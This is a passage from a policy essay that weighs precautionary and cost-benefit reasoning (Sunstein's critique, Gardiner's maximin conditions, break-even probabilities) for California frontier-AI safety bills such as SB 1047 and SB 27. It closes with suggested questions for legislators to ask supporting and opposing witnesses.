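Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) objects that such a principle is "literally paralyzing", since every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Enacting SB 1047 might have slowed useful research, and vetoing it might have left a dangerous model unchecked, so a principle that forbids risky choices would forbid both. Sunstein argues that people who think the principle favors one option are usually considering only some of the risks. Officials who saw a veto as simply cautious may have made this mistake.

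Sunstein's later work considers a narrower principle, for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. It draws on the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In one you either win $100 or get shot, and in the other you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second looks wiser. Gardiner, adapting John Rawls, limits the rule to cases where

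- nobody can assign reliable probabilities,
- the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and
- the worst outcome is unacceptable.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

The second condition is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. Applying maximin to every conceivable disaster could also use up a society's resources on the first few, leaving nothing for smaller harms that are almost certain. Earlier writers treated nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases for maximin, but Sunstein thinks those examples now look badly out of date.

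Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, also works poorly for most frontier safety bills. These bills reduce the risk of a catastrophe but don't eliminate it. If SB 1047 had become law, the worst outcome would have been a catastrophe plus the cost of the bill. That is slightly worse than a catastrophe alone, so maximin, read literally, would have favored the veto. It could support a ban that removed the danger, but a ban would also give up the most benefits.

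Supporters of a moderate bill therefore can't appeal to the worst case to avoid judging likelihood. Sunstein himself favors a more flexible approach, in which officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they would lose by guarding against it. They can often answer these questions roughly without any probabilities. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting to learn more would be unwise. Published safety plans and incident reports pass this test easily because they cost so little. SB 27's limits on computing power might also pass, but only if the danger is grave enough to justify slower progress.

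### Enormous losses and tiny chances

A large enough *L* can make almost any bill look worthwhile. If human extinction counts as a loss of $10 quadrillion, the break-even chance in the original example falls to one in 200,000. Few people could be sure the risk was lower than that, so an advocate could defend a useless or oppressive law by describing a terrible enough disaster.

Opponents of a bill can also multiply a small probability by a very large loss. If a bill had even a 0.1 percent chance of forfeiting the $14 quadrillion in benefits that Stuart Russell estimates, its expected cost would be $14 trillion. When both sides use numbers this large, the result depends on which improbable scenario the legislator heard most recently.

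Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic is a sensible defense. A legislator can insist on a specific chain of events, with evidence for each link, before putting a number on the outcome. It also helps to check whether a bill would still be worth passing to address a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that cost $1 trillion. If it would, legislators don't have to decide how much preventing extinction is worth. The objection is weaker against estimates like Saeri and colleagues', because 12 or 21 percent is not a tiny probability.

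### Bills that barely reduce the risk

I think the most serious objection to many safety bills concerns *r*, the share of the risk that the bill would remove. A catastrophe could come from a developer outside the state's reach, as Lofgren and Eshoo warned, or from one that files the required paperwork and still makes a mistake. If *r* is zero, the bill prevents nothing, however likely the catastrophe is. *r* could even be negative, meaning the bill adds to the risk, if the law drove research to places with weaker oversight or made the public complacent, as Newsom feared SB 1047 would.

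Supporters can reply that *r* doesn't have to be large. If *p* is 20 percent and the other figures stay the same, a bill that removes just 2.5 percent of the risk is worth passing. Several leading developers are based in California, and a company that improves its security for one state will probably improve it for everyone.

That reply still needs evidence. There are many estimates of *p*, but hardly anyone publishes an estimate of how much a particular clause would reduce it. A sponsor who talks at length about the danger and briefly about the bill may be hoping nobody notices that evidence of the danger isn't evidence that the bill would reduce it. Amendments that lower a bill's cost to win votes may also remove most of its effect.

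### What slower AI would cost

Opponents are right that delay can kill people. Suppose a bill delayed by one year a medical treatment that would have saved 10,000 lives in that time. At $10 million a life, the bill's cost, *C*, would be $100 billion, and the break-even chance would rise from 5 to 50 percent. If a law slowed American developers but not foreign rivals, the country might also lose an advantage in defending itself.

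How much this matters depends on the bill. An opponent of a disclosure law has to explain how publishing a safety plan would delay a cancer drug, and I have not seen a convincing explanation. SB 27 would slow some progress by design. Its supporters already accept this, so they can't treat *q* as a 50 percent chance, and the argument is about how much people would lose and how much safer they would be. If the bill were certain to cost $100 billion and removed 40 percent of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would break even if the chance of that catastrophe without the bill were 25 percent.

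Racing has dangers too. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave competition between developers or states a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards, and a 7 percent chance with them. A legislator who considers the security risk of slowing down should also consider the risk of a mistake made by rushing.

### Questions for witnesses

None of this requires a legislator to calculate anything during a hearing. The rule mainly helps to identify what to ask. These questions are for a witness who opposes a bill:

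- **Which clause causes the harm, and how?** A witness who can point to a line gives staff something to check. One who says only that the bill is dangerous has given much weaker evidence.
- **What wording would remove your objection?** If the witness offers an amendment, the next thing to ask is whether the organization would then stop opposing the bill. If no wording would do, as with Lofgren's objection to SB 1047, the disagreement is about the risk itself.
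- **Who would bear the cost, and over how many years?** This separates harm to the public from a company's lost profits, and makes it possible to compare the cost with the risk over the same period.
- **Could the legislature undo the damage by repealing the law?** If so, a trial period may be enough.

A witness who supports the bill should have to answer questions that are just as specific:

- **What catastrophe do you expect, by when, and how likely is it without this bill?** An estimate with no date can't be compared with a yearly cost.
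- **At which step would the bill prevent it?** The witness should be able to describe one realistic disaster and name the clause that would interrupt it. This is the quickest way to find out whether *r* is close to zero.
- **Which duty could we drop with the least loss of safety?** Sponsors will probably have to give something up, and it is better to learn the order of importance before the bargaining starts.
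- **What would the law cost if it worked exactly as you intend?** A supporter who answers "nothing" probably hasn't thought about it.

Both witnesses should also say what evidence from the next two years would change their minds. An opponent might name a serious incident that the bill would have caught, or audits that turned out to be cheap. A supporter might name a run of incident reports that led to no useful action.
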